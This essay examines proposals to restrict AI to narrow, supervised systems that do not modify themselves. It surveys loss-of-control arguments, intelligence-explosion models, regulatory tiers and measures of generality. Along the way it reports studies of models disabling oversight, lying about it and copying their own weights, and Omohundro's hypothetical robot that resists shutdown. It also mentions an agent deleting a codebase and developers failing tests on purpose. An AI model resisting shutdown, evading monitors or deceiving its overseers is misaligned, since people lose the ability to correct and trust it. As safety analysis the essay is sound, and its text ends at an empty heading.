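# Restricting AI to narrow, semi-autonomous systems that do not modify themselves

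## What the proposal is and what danger it answers

Restricting AI to narrow, semi-autonomous systems is one proposal for avoiding a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Under its plainest version, developers build AI only for bounded work, such as hauling ore in a mine or checking parts on a production line. People supervise each system while it runs and can stop it, and no system contains a part that rewrites the system.

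*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a milder proposal, which would bar only systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Restricting AI to narrow systems is stricter because it rules out all general systems, including many that people already use every day.

### The basic concepts

A narrow system, such as a chess program, performs well only on a bounded set of tasks. A general-purpose model performs many unrelated kinds of task, such as summarising a report and writing computer code, and developers can adapt it to new work. Some systems are hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, classes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as better than any human at its task but neither autonomous nor general. However, the *International AI Safety Report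 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, lists AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose because people can adapt models of this kind to other jobs, such as designing small proteins.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving them. It is separate from narrowness, since a narrow system can be autonomous and a general one can be closely supervised. A semi-autonomous haul truck drives itself along a mapped road while a controller watches and can halt it. An agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself, may need far less attention. A capable agent told to cut a mine's fuel bill might read the invoices, write to suppliers and change the dispatch software without anyone approving the steps.

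Most modern AI runs on neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. A locked model, such as a camera model that spots cracked castings, keeps the same weights for as long as it is in use. If it retrains itself each night on the day's images, it is self-modifying. A program that edits its own code or grants itself new permissions is also self-modifying. When an engineer retrains the camera model, tests it and installs the new version, the model changes too, but a person made that change and can answer for it.

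A locked model can be part of a system that keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. If the software around a locked model lets it save notes for later use, install tools or write new programs, its behaviour can change a great deal even though its weights stay the same.

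Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Bengio and colleagues describe main training runs that occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. For example, 20,000 chips each doing 10^15 useful operations a second would perform roughly 10^26 FLOP in 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds). Aguirre wants governments to cap training compute, partly because only a handful of companies make the chips. However, it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

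### An agent with the wrong goal

The restriction addresses a danger that has two steps. The first involves a capable, general agent whose goal differs from the one its makers intended. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's actions reliably push towards, whether or not the system has feelings or consciousness.

AI systems can easily acquire the wrong goals. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a wrong goal that fitted every training example. Developers can also reward the wrong thing directly. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the people who judged them but no more accurate.

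The argument that a wrong goal, a nuisance in a weak system, becomes dangerous in a capable one owes much to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract those tendencies. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off and breaks into other machines to copy itself.

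Suppose a robot chooses whichever plan leads to the most chess victories. It cannot win games while switched off, so plans in which it stays on score higher. More processors would let it search further ahead and win more often, so plans that obtain them also score higher. If its engineers changed its goal to playing draughts, it would win fewer chess games, so by its current standard the change is a loss. The robot need not be hostile to have these intermediate aims. Almost any other open-ended goal would produce the same ones, which is why writers on the subject call the pattern instrumental convergence.

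The argument applies only if the robot can represent its off switch, its engineers and the other machines, and make plans about them. An ordinary chess program cannot form a plan to stay switched on, even if it plays far better than any person, because it searches only board positions. The argument therefore applies to systems that combine goal-seeking with broad knowledge of the world, which are the systems the restriction would keep people from building.

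This result is usually called loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), defines it as the risk that humans lose the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe case requires a system with capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment setting that gives it the opportunity.

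Laboratory studies have produced some of the predicted behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 such studies on whether they measured what they set out to measure, covered it fully and would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". The evidence on strategic deception pointed towards the danger, while the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and of whether it is under test) leaned slightly against it. The two studies of autonomous replication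 contradicted each other.

That grade describes the quality of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. It covers only systems released up to mid-2025. They add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours may be one that no responsible researcher could run. Someone who wants conclusive experiments before accepting any restriction may therefore be asking for experiments that nobody should do.

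Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. In February 2026, they offered the reassurance that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to pose this danger. The best agents could then reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That reassurance is now much weaker, because agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

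### Machines that design better machines

An agent of roughly human ability that resists correction would be a serious problem, but people might still contain it. The second step explains why they might not have long to try. It comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

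Good argued for building the machine. His paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building it early, and he expected one by 2000. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Many quotations leave out that proviso, but a longer extract on the reading site Bookmate includes it. The first step of the danger is a reason to doubt that the machine would be so docile.

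In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later turned the passage into explicit premises. He argued that there will be human-level AI, that AI beyond the human level will follow soon after, and that AI far beyond it will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and Chalmers lists "active prevention" among the things that could prevent this. The restriction is one form of it. Someone can accept Good's reasoning in full and support a rule that stops the process from starting for that very reason.

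The speed of the process is another assumption. Chalmers separates growth in intelligence from growth in speed and gives a simple model of the latter. Suppose human-level machines take two years to double the speed of computers, and then do their own design work on the faster computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, so speed would rise without limit within that time. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but the limit may be far above human ability.

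A sceptic can attack the growth itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence I grows at the rate

dI/dt = O/R

where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R, the "recalcitrance", is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system contributes to its own improvement, O rises with its intelligence, say as αI + β, where β is the effort of outside researchers. With R constant at k, the solution is

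I(t) = (I₀ + β/α)·e^(αt/k) − β/α

where I₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth. If α/k were 0.5 a year, intelligence would eventually double about every 1.4 years. But suppose that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so that R also rises in proportion to I. Then the growth rate settles towards a constant, and the curve becomes a straight line with no explosion in it.

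Benthall thinks the second case is more likely, at least for prediction, which most intelligent work depends on. A program that rewrites itself can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without new data, and to get new data it must interact with the outside world.

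This is a good argument about a sealed program that can work only on its own code. It is weaker against a company that uses AI to do AI research, because the company also buys chips and gathers data. Even linear improvement could be unsafe if it were fast enough to leave people behind. Benthall does not present the argument as decisive, but it does show that an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find compared with how quickly the machines get better at finding them, which nobody has measured.

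### What each part of the restriction blocks

Restricting a system to bounded work reduces the danger most, because it addresses both steps. A system with information only about roads, loads and obstacles cannot plan ways around its supervisors or design AI. It can still have a wrong goal. A self-driving truck whose training rewarded speed too heavily may injure someone, but the harm is limited to roughly what a truck can do.

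Human supervision applies to the first step, where people correct the system. It also limits opportunity, the third of Bengio and colleagues' conditions, because supervisors decide what the system may touch. Supervision alone is weak protection. If the first step is right, a capable general agent has reasons to evade its supervisors, so supervision is most dependable for systems too limited to try.

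The ban on self-modification has two purposes. The first is to keep the running system the same as the one people tested. *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (2009), a companion talk to Omohundro's paper, explains that a change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards, and that a change made for efficiency could subtly alter its goals. The second purpose is to block Good's intelligence explosion, but the ban's wording falls short because Good's machine designs a different machine rather than rewriting itself. A model that cannot modify itself can write the training code for its successor, which obeys the ban but still contributes to the process Good described. The Code of Practice covers both routes, since it lists "self-improvement" and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" separately among the sources of loss of control.

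### A change of course

In late 2026 the industry is far from following the proposal. General-purpose models dominate, increasingly work as agents, and write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, cites early signs that highly autonomous, general-purpose, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern". It also points out that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing such systems, which other developers could not prevent by engineering their own systems carefully. Adopting the restriction now would require governments and companies to abandon the main line of AI development, whereas ten years ago they would only have had to decide not to start on it.

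Whether AI should be restricted in this way depends on three questions. First, which systems would be allowed? Experts already disagree about a protein-folding program. Second, can anyone enforce the limit when developers would profit from crossing it and users would welcome the result? Third, would the allowed systems be safe? A narrow system can still do great harm at its one task, and many narrow systems working together may do things that none of them could do alone.

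## Choosing which property to restrict

The basic proposal limits a system's range of tasks, its autonomy and its self-modification. A government might prefer to limit only one of these, or to limit how capable systems become or whether they have goals. Each choice permits different systems and fails in a different way. The most developed proposals rest on the claim that removing a single property is enough. If that is true, people would give up much less, because they could keep every system that lacks that property.

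### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

"Human-level AI" is a poor description of what a government should forbid. Aguirre points out that people differ too widely in ability for there to be one human level. A machine can also be far better than people at arithmetic but worse at planning. Aguirre instead proposes barring the combination of autonomy, generality (including the ability to learn new tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks), and he defines AGI by that combination. Full AGI would have all three at or above the level of top human experts.

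One argument against combining high autonomy, generality and high intelligence is that the resulting system is hard to predict. A chess program may make moves that no person could foresee, but it will only play chess. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it turned out to have many abilities they had neither intended nor expected. Nobody can list in advance everything a general system needs to be tested for. High intelligence makes its unexpected actions more effective, and high autonomy means nobody reviews them before they take effect.

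A system that lacks one of these properties is less dangerous. A general agent that is bad at its work fails before it accomplishes much. A highly capable adviser that cannot act leaves every action to a person, and a highly capable system that can only drive can behave unexpectedly only on the road.

Aguirre uses the name "tool AI" for controllable systems that do not combine autonomy, generality and high capability. *Engineering the future*, on the Keep The Future Human website, gives examples. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is very capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need much more care. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can injure someone but is not dangerous by nature,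 and AGI to a pet tiger.

This scheme permits much that the plain restriction would forbid, including expert general systems that only answer questions and general agents of modest ability. Aguirre defines three properties that would exempt a system's developers from the strictest legal liability. A "weak" system performs below human experts at its intended tasks. A "narrow" one has a fixed and quite limited scope, for which its developers specifically designed and trained it. A "passive" one can do very little without direct human control, "even under modest modification". The condition about modification matters because a short program can turn a chatbot into an agent by feeding its answers back to it and carrying them out.

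The three properties are also less separate than the scheme suggests. Aguirre notes that a worker who gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). At 99.9% per step, the success rate is 98%. A company that reduces its chatbot's mistakes therefore also makes it better able to work alone, even if that wasn't the aim. Aguirre gave a 90% chance that developers would reach human-level agency by combining existing methods. Keeping autonomy low while intelligence rises takes deliberate, continuing effort.

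### Counting the properties

The Future of Life Institute, to which Aguirre belongs, turned the analysis into a set of rules. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) assigns each system a tier equal to the number of properties it has to a high degree, and places any system that uses too much computing power in a fifth tier.

| Tier | Strong properties | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
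|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | One | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of an estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including a permanent off switch |
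| 4 | Any, above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Tier 2 is modeled on the licensing of American nuclear power stations, whose operators must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. Tier 3 was close to a ban when the institute proposed it, because it required proofs that were then possible only for quite short programs and simple properties. A month later, Aguirre published a less strict version that requires Tier 3 developers to make a documented case that the risk is bounded.

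AlphaGo belongs in Tier 1 because its only strong property is intelligence. The Future of Life Institute puts GPT-3 in Tier 1 because it is general but not very competent, and OpenAI's later o3 model in Tier 2 because it is both general and expert. A current chatbot that also works for hours as an agent has all three properties and would be in Tier 3.

A driverless car has strong autonomy and weak generality. It is in Tier 1 if it drives worse than an expert and Tier 2 if it drives as well as one, so its maker would face heavier duties for improving it. A mine truck is harder to classify. The institute counts autonomy as strong when a system acts "without significant human oversight or intervention". A truck might not meet that test if it has its own attentive controller, but it probably would if one controller oversaw a fleet of thirty. The mine could therefore move the truck up a tier by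 cutting staff, without changing its software.

Counting also gives the three properties equal weight, which ranks some systems oddly. The institute cites MuZero, a program that taught itself several board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in Tier 2, above GPT-4, which the institute cites as strong only in generality. An expert driverless car shares a tier with o3, although only o3 could give advice on making a weapon. The tiers are a reasonable way to decide who needs inspecting, but they do not measure how dangerous a system is.

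### Methods for lowering each property

In May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research, and they took up Aguirre's three properties. They judged that a future self-driving car that drove better than any human would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because of its low generality. They also named a method for lowering each property.

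Sandboxing restricts an agent's autonomy by limiting the environment it can affect. One cited example is an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A sandboxed agent could have deleted only a copy. But much of the work people want from an agent requires access to real files and accounts, and every permission that makes it more useful also weakens the sandbox a little.

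To limit generality, they propose unlearning, in which developers alter a trained model so that it loses a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of biological weapons. So far, others have been able to restore the lost abilities with modest further training. Even perfect unlearning would not make a system narrow in the sense of the plain restriction, because a chatbot without knowledge of pathogens can still write software, negotiate and plan.

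The proposal for restricting intelligence is to use systems only as capable as the job requires, since many people use chatbots for simple questions and summaries that don't need the best model. This would save money as well as reduce risk. It would work less well against a determined user, who can break a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and give each one to a less capable system. The Singapore group concedes that none of these methods is always reliable, or always competitive with unrestricted systems.

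### Tools that advise but do not act

The best-known case for removing autonomy alone comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. Its researchers wanted to work out how to give such an AI goals that were safe for humanity, but Karnofsky objected that it might not need goals at all.

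His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than any person. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in one step of a program:

1. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D.
2. The tool displays A, with its likely consequences and the alternatives. The agent carries out A.

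If programmers can separate calculating a result from acting to bring it about, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought this was possible for almost all existing software and probably for AGI too. Such a tool would have no reason to deceive its user, because it isn't programmed to bring about the result it has calculated.

Karnofsky also answered three objections. The first was that AGI will arise from a program rewriting itself and so must be an agent. He replied that people could run a self-improvement process for a fixed number of rounds and end up with a better tool. The second was that a tool would take dangerous actions to gather data. He answered that it can treat its data as fixed and suggest what to collect, and that people can drop particular review steps once these have proved reliable. The third was that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. He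 thought such a person would also ignore safety theory, so he saw security as the remedy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that the word "display" makes the task sound much easier than it is. A general planner cannot examine every possible plan, so it must use shortcuts, and its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request. People also cannot always check the answer. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, no biologist can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted.

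Programmers might then instruct the tool to prefer answers that its user will understand and believe, but this rewards the tool for influencing the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The tool's scoring would rate this answer as excellent because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

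Yudkowsky claimed only that tools needed the same specialists as agents did, not that tools were the wrong choice. But his reply does show a weakness in Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps. Google Maps is safe partly because it only advises, but also because it only has information about roads. It has no model of the driver's fears, so its programmers could not make it frighten anyone into taking a shorter route. The example therefore supports making AI narrow at least as well as it supports making AI passive.

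Yudkowsky also points out that most software acts directly instead of making suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking, and a factory robot moves its own arm. Nobody could approve each turn of a mine haul truck's wheel in time. A strict ban on autonomy would therefore rule out the physical work that the plain restriction is meant to permit, while leaving a superhuman general adviser legal.

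### Predictors without goals

A more recent proposal removes goals as well as most actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another). They claim that an AI system needs all three to cause a loss of control, and that removing any one would prevent most forms of it.

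This claim resembles Aguirre's but uses three different properties. Aguirre's autonomy covers affordances and goals, and the "intelligence" pillar covers competence and breadth. A general adviser with a hidden goal lacks autonomy in Aguirre's sense, yet it fully has the intelligence and goal pillars. It also has a little of the third, affordances, because its words are a kind of action.

The system that Bengio and colleagues propose is a "Scientist AI", which explains the world and does not try to change it. One part, the world model, generates theories about what caused the data. The other, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability that Y is true. It does so by averaging over the theories T, given the data D:

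P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the more briefly it can be stated. Suppose the question is whether opening a valve will cause an explosion. One theory, with a weight of 0.7, gives a 1% chance, and another, with a weight of 0.3, gives 50%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 1%. The weighted average is about 16%, which would persuade most engineers to leave the valve shut.

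The safety argument is that each question has only one correct probability, so a well-trained system has no freedom to choose an answer because of the effects it would have. The designers also want the system to keep no memory or aims between questions. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they can ask it to predict events in an imagined world where it does not exist. An early version could serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another system's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set level.

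In 2025 the Scientist AI was a research plan. Its training methods had worked only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate, and real training only approximates the unique correct answer. Bengio and colleagues also describe how a user could undo the design by building an agent around the model, even though the model itself has no goal. A simple program could query the model for what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, feed back the result and repeat.

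A Scientist AI would also be general, so the plain restriction would forbid it. The two proposals differ even more sharply over one of its intended uses, helping researchers build superintelligent systems more safely, because supporters of the restriction want nobody to build those systems at all.

Bengio and colleagues' proposal for narrow agents is much closer to the plain restriction, and of all the systems they discuss, it best fits a mine truck. Developers can train a system only on data for one task, or distil it from a general model by training a small model to imitate the larger one on that task. They can then confine its actions to the same field, such as driving a car or running laboratory equipment, and add a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues think such agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, but do not promise zero risk and warn that several narrow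 systems might collude.

### A ban on self-modification

Yudkowsky also described the early proposal most similar to the rule against self-modification. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a scenario in which the first AI powerful enough to change the course of history runs on algorithms that people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its power might come from a very large computer cluster. People would continuously monitor its processes and every problem it was trying to solve.

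This proposal is much less restrictive than it may appear. The system in the example can work out how proteins fold and build nanotechnology, so it is neither narrow nor weak. The proposal bans self-modification to make the system easier to understand and watch. The other conditions fit current systems poorly, because engineers understand the procedure that trains a neural network but mostly cannot read the resulting weights. Even a locked model is not a "known algorithm" whose reasoning a supervisor could follow.

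A ban on self-modification alone would still permit a superhuman general agent, as long as it didn't modify itself. Aguirre would forbid systems that can autonomously improve themselves in addition to limiting the three properties. Combining the two seems right, since a system that never changes can still pursue the wrong goal.

The ban may also be less necessary than its supporters think. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the result, because its more capable successor might not share its goals. People worry about more capable AI for the same reason. Salib concludes that regulators should put more effort into other risks.

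The argument applies to a system that has goals to protect and is free to refuse. It is less reassuring when a company orders a compliant model to write better training code. It also doesn't address the ban's other purpose, keeping a system the same as the one people tested.

### An adviser whom everyone obeys

A general adviser is the hardest case for the claim that removing one property is enough. Suppose a mining company buys a superhuman system that can only display text. It recommends where to dig, which suppliers to drop and what software to install. Its advice is nearly always better than the managers' own ideas, and after a year they approve all of it, usually without reading the reasons.

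This system is general and intelligent but not autonomous, so counting properties puts it in Tier 2. In practice it runs the company, and an agent with direct control of the accounts and machines would do the same things only a little sooner. In an old discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a participant asked what separates, at the level of the machine, a tool ordered to reach a goal from an agent programmed with the same goal. There is very little difference when people carry out every instruction the tool gives.

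How bad this is depends on how the system chooses its advice. If it selects whatever text it expects to produce the best results, it will account for how the managers will react, and persuading them becomes part of the plan. The tool that harmed the patient in Yudkowsky's example worked this way. Keep The Future Human lists personalised persuasion and manipulation among the serious dangers of tool AI, and an adviser that needs human approval gains more from them than an agent that doesn't need it.

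An adviser without goals is safer because its mistakes are not all biased in the same direction, but it can still cause problems when many people follow its advice. Suppose a navigation service predicts traffic as though nobody will follow its directions, then sends every driver down the same empty street. The street fills up and the prediction is wrong. If the service accounts for its own influence, it has to choose among several forecasts that would each come true once people acted on them. The Scientist AI avoids steering people in this way by making predictions about an imagined world where its answers have no effect, but it loses some accuracy when many people act on those predictions.

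Aguirre's Keep The Future Human partly answers this by requiring people to be "deeply and centrally involved" in what a tool does and not to delegate key decisions to it. The mining company breaks that condition, so its adviser is no longer a tool. This saves the definition but makes it much harder to apply, because a system's autonomy then depends on how managers use it. An inspector who examines the model in a laboratory, perhaps before those managers have bought it, will find it perfectly passive. Karnofsky's suggestion that people drop review steps once the system has proved reliable is sensible management, but it gives the system autonomy in the same way.

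A rule based on consent has the same problem. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible society in which narrow systems may affect the public on their own, but AGI may do more than suggest actions or work in closed settings only if the people affected agree in advance. Such a rule gives little protection if people agree to everything. It also leaves narrow systems unrestricted, including the social media algorithms that influence millions of users by choosing what they see.

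Now suppose the same company never overrides its haul trucks. A truck may hit someone, and lax supervision makes that more likely, but the truck cannot choose suppliers or install software, however much the company defers to it. Unlike removing autonomy, removing generality does not depend on people continuing to check the system. A limit on intelligence falls somewhere in between. Aguirre notes that better surrounding software, or more computing power for each answer, can make an existing model considerably more capable, so a system that was weak at release may not stay weak.

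Removing one property is therefore enough only if nobody can easily restore it. Users can restore autonomy by writing a short program or by no longer reading what they approve. Making a truck's driving software general would take new data and a great deal of training, so generality is the best single property to restrict. Even so, Bengio and colleagues limit two of their pillars, although they believe one would be enough, because each is a matter of degree and any safeguard can fail. The same reasoning favours keeping a controller for the truck.

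## Measuring how general a system is

A law that restricts generality needs a test that an inspector can carry out. Many systems fall between clearly narrow ones, such as a mine truck, and clearly general ones, such as a chatbot. Researchers have proposed several measures, partly because they disagree about whether generality means doing many things, learning new things quickly, or resembling a person.

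### Counting tasks

The simplest measure is a count. An inspector tests the system on a list of tasks and records

N = the number of tasks on which the system scores at least θ

where θ is the pass mark. The system is general if N reaches a chosen cut-off.

In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) compared four possible tests of generality while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The tests were quantity (how many distinct tasks a system can do), performance (how well it does them), adaptability (how easily it takes on new ones) and emergence (whether it gains abilities that nobody trained it for as it grows). They wanted a test that was practical, fitted every kind of AI and would not go out of date. The draft law's definition was so broad that it might have covered simple statistical methods such as linear regression. In a survey of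 European start-ups, 45% said their products met the definition and another 13% were unsure.

Counting the tasks a system can do requires a minimum standard of performance. Without one, almost any text program would count as general, since even a crude autocomplete program could in theory write a whole report. The count also depends on which list of tasks is used. One proposal set the cut-off at about ten tasks from an official EU list, but no such list existed. O*NET, a database of American occupations, offers one list of about 19,500 tasks and another of about 300 broader activities. On the longer list, recommending economic policies and advising on them are separate tasks.

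Suppose an inspector gives three systems these scores out of 100, with a pass mark of 70. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Haul-truck controller | Protein-structure predictor | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a loaded truck along a mapped road | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Predict a protein's shape | 0 | 92 | 15 |
| Summarise an accident report | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Write a shift-scheduling program | 0 | 0 | 85 |
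| Plan a month of maintenance | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Translate a safety notice | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| **Tasks passed** | **1** | **1** | **4** |

Suppose a system counts as general if it passes at least half the tasks on the list. Only the chat model qualifies. The truck controller's maker then objects that driving is really five tasks: following the road, keeping a safe distance, stopping for obstacles, reversing up to the shovel and tipping the load. The inspector agrees, and the list grows to ten tasks. The truck controller passes five of them (50%) and the chat model four (40%), so the truck controller now counts as general and the chat model as narrow.

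The maker could also argue that the last four tasks are all office work. If those are merged and driving is left whole, the list has three tasks, each system passes one, and none counts as general. Raising the pass mark to 90 has a similar effect, since the chat model then passes only two of the original six tasks.

Developers will notice this, and Uuk and his co-authors warn that companies may deliberately fail tests to stay under a threshold. This chat model would need to fail only two. An inspector can prevent some of the manipulation by setting the task list before any developer sees it and grouping tasks by the knowledge they require. The five driving tasks would stay together because they all require knowledge of roads, loads and obstacles, while translation and programming would remain separate. Grouping the tasks still takes judgement, but the inspector makes that judgement instead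 of the developer.

### Succeeding at every easy task

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, tried to measure generality in a way that doesn't depend on how questions are grouped. They describe two agents that each average 0.625 on six tasks of four questions each. The first agent looks more general when the questions are grouped by task, because it gets some marks on every task while the second fails two tasks completely. When the same questions are grouped by subject, however, the first agent has failed every question in one subject. The second agent's failures follow a simpler pattern, since it reliably answers easy questions and mostly fails hard ones.

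They therefore call an agent general if it solves all kinds of tasks up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Then

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

Here Ψ is the agent's capability and Γ is its generality. M gives more weight to successes on hard tasks, and S, the spread, is large when the agent succeeds on hard tasks but fails on easier ones.

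On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, an agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5 and an M of 12.5. Its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty also has a capability of 5, but its M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs completing series of letters. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall, so an average score would have hidden that they were less general than most of the people. They solved hard series with such steps but failed easy series of other kinds.

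The measure also suggests an advantage of general systems. Anyone who knows that a perfectly general agent can do a hard task also knows that it can do every easier one. This is compatible with Aguirre's argument that general systems are hard to predict, because the measure predicts success at assigned tasks, while Aguirre worries about abilities that nobody thought to test and actions that nobody requested.

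As a legal test, the measure has two weaknesses. A weak assistant that solves only the easiest task of every kind has infinite generality, so a regulator would also have to consider capability. The result also depends on which tasks the testers include, and it can show that a program is narrow only if some of them fall outside the program's speciality. Chess programs at a 2005 world championship could only play chess, but they averaged 0.73 on a version of the scale that runs from −1 to 1, because programs that beat strong opponents usually beat weak ones too.

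### Learning efficiently

A developer can obtain skill at almost any single task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. For this reason, François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures how efficiently a system learns and not how much it can already do. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)]

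For each task, ω is the value people place on it and θ is the level of skill it requires. The sum covers every course of training C that would bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C). G is how far the final test departs from the training. P is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and E is how much relevant new information it took in.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with G at 0.6 and P at 0.2. If one needs an E of 0.1 and the other an E of 0.4, their ratios are 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1. By this measure, the faster learner is twice as intelligent at that task.

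Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because the definitions depend on the shortest program that solves each task, and no general method can find it. Chollet instead built a test called ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice should help little. A typical person can solve most of them without training.

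AI systems have improved quickly on the harder version, ARC-AGI-2. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.1 solved 17.6% of the puzzles and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 54.2%. By April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 85%. These percentages are only loosely related to Chollet's formula. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

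*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also supports measuring learning speed. It argues that a test of present performance has to cover an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas speed of adaptation gives a clear number. For a safety rule, though, the formula is too lenient towards systems that learn slowly from enormous amounts of data. A chat model trained on much of the internet gets a lower score because of all that experience, but it can still write malicious software.

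Chollet also applies the formula to the learning process. A training procedure can be intelligent in this sense, while the finished network that plays one game is a "skill program", a fixed product of that intelligence. This description fits a locked truck controller well but not a locked chat model, because the chat model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions without any change to its weights.

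### Comparing systems with people

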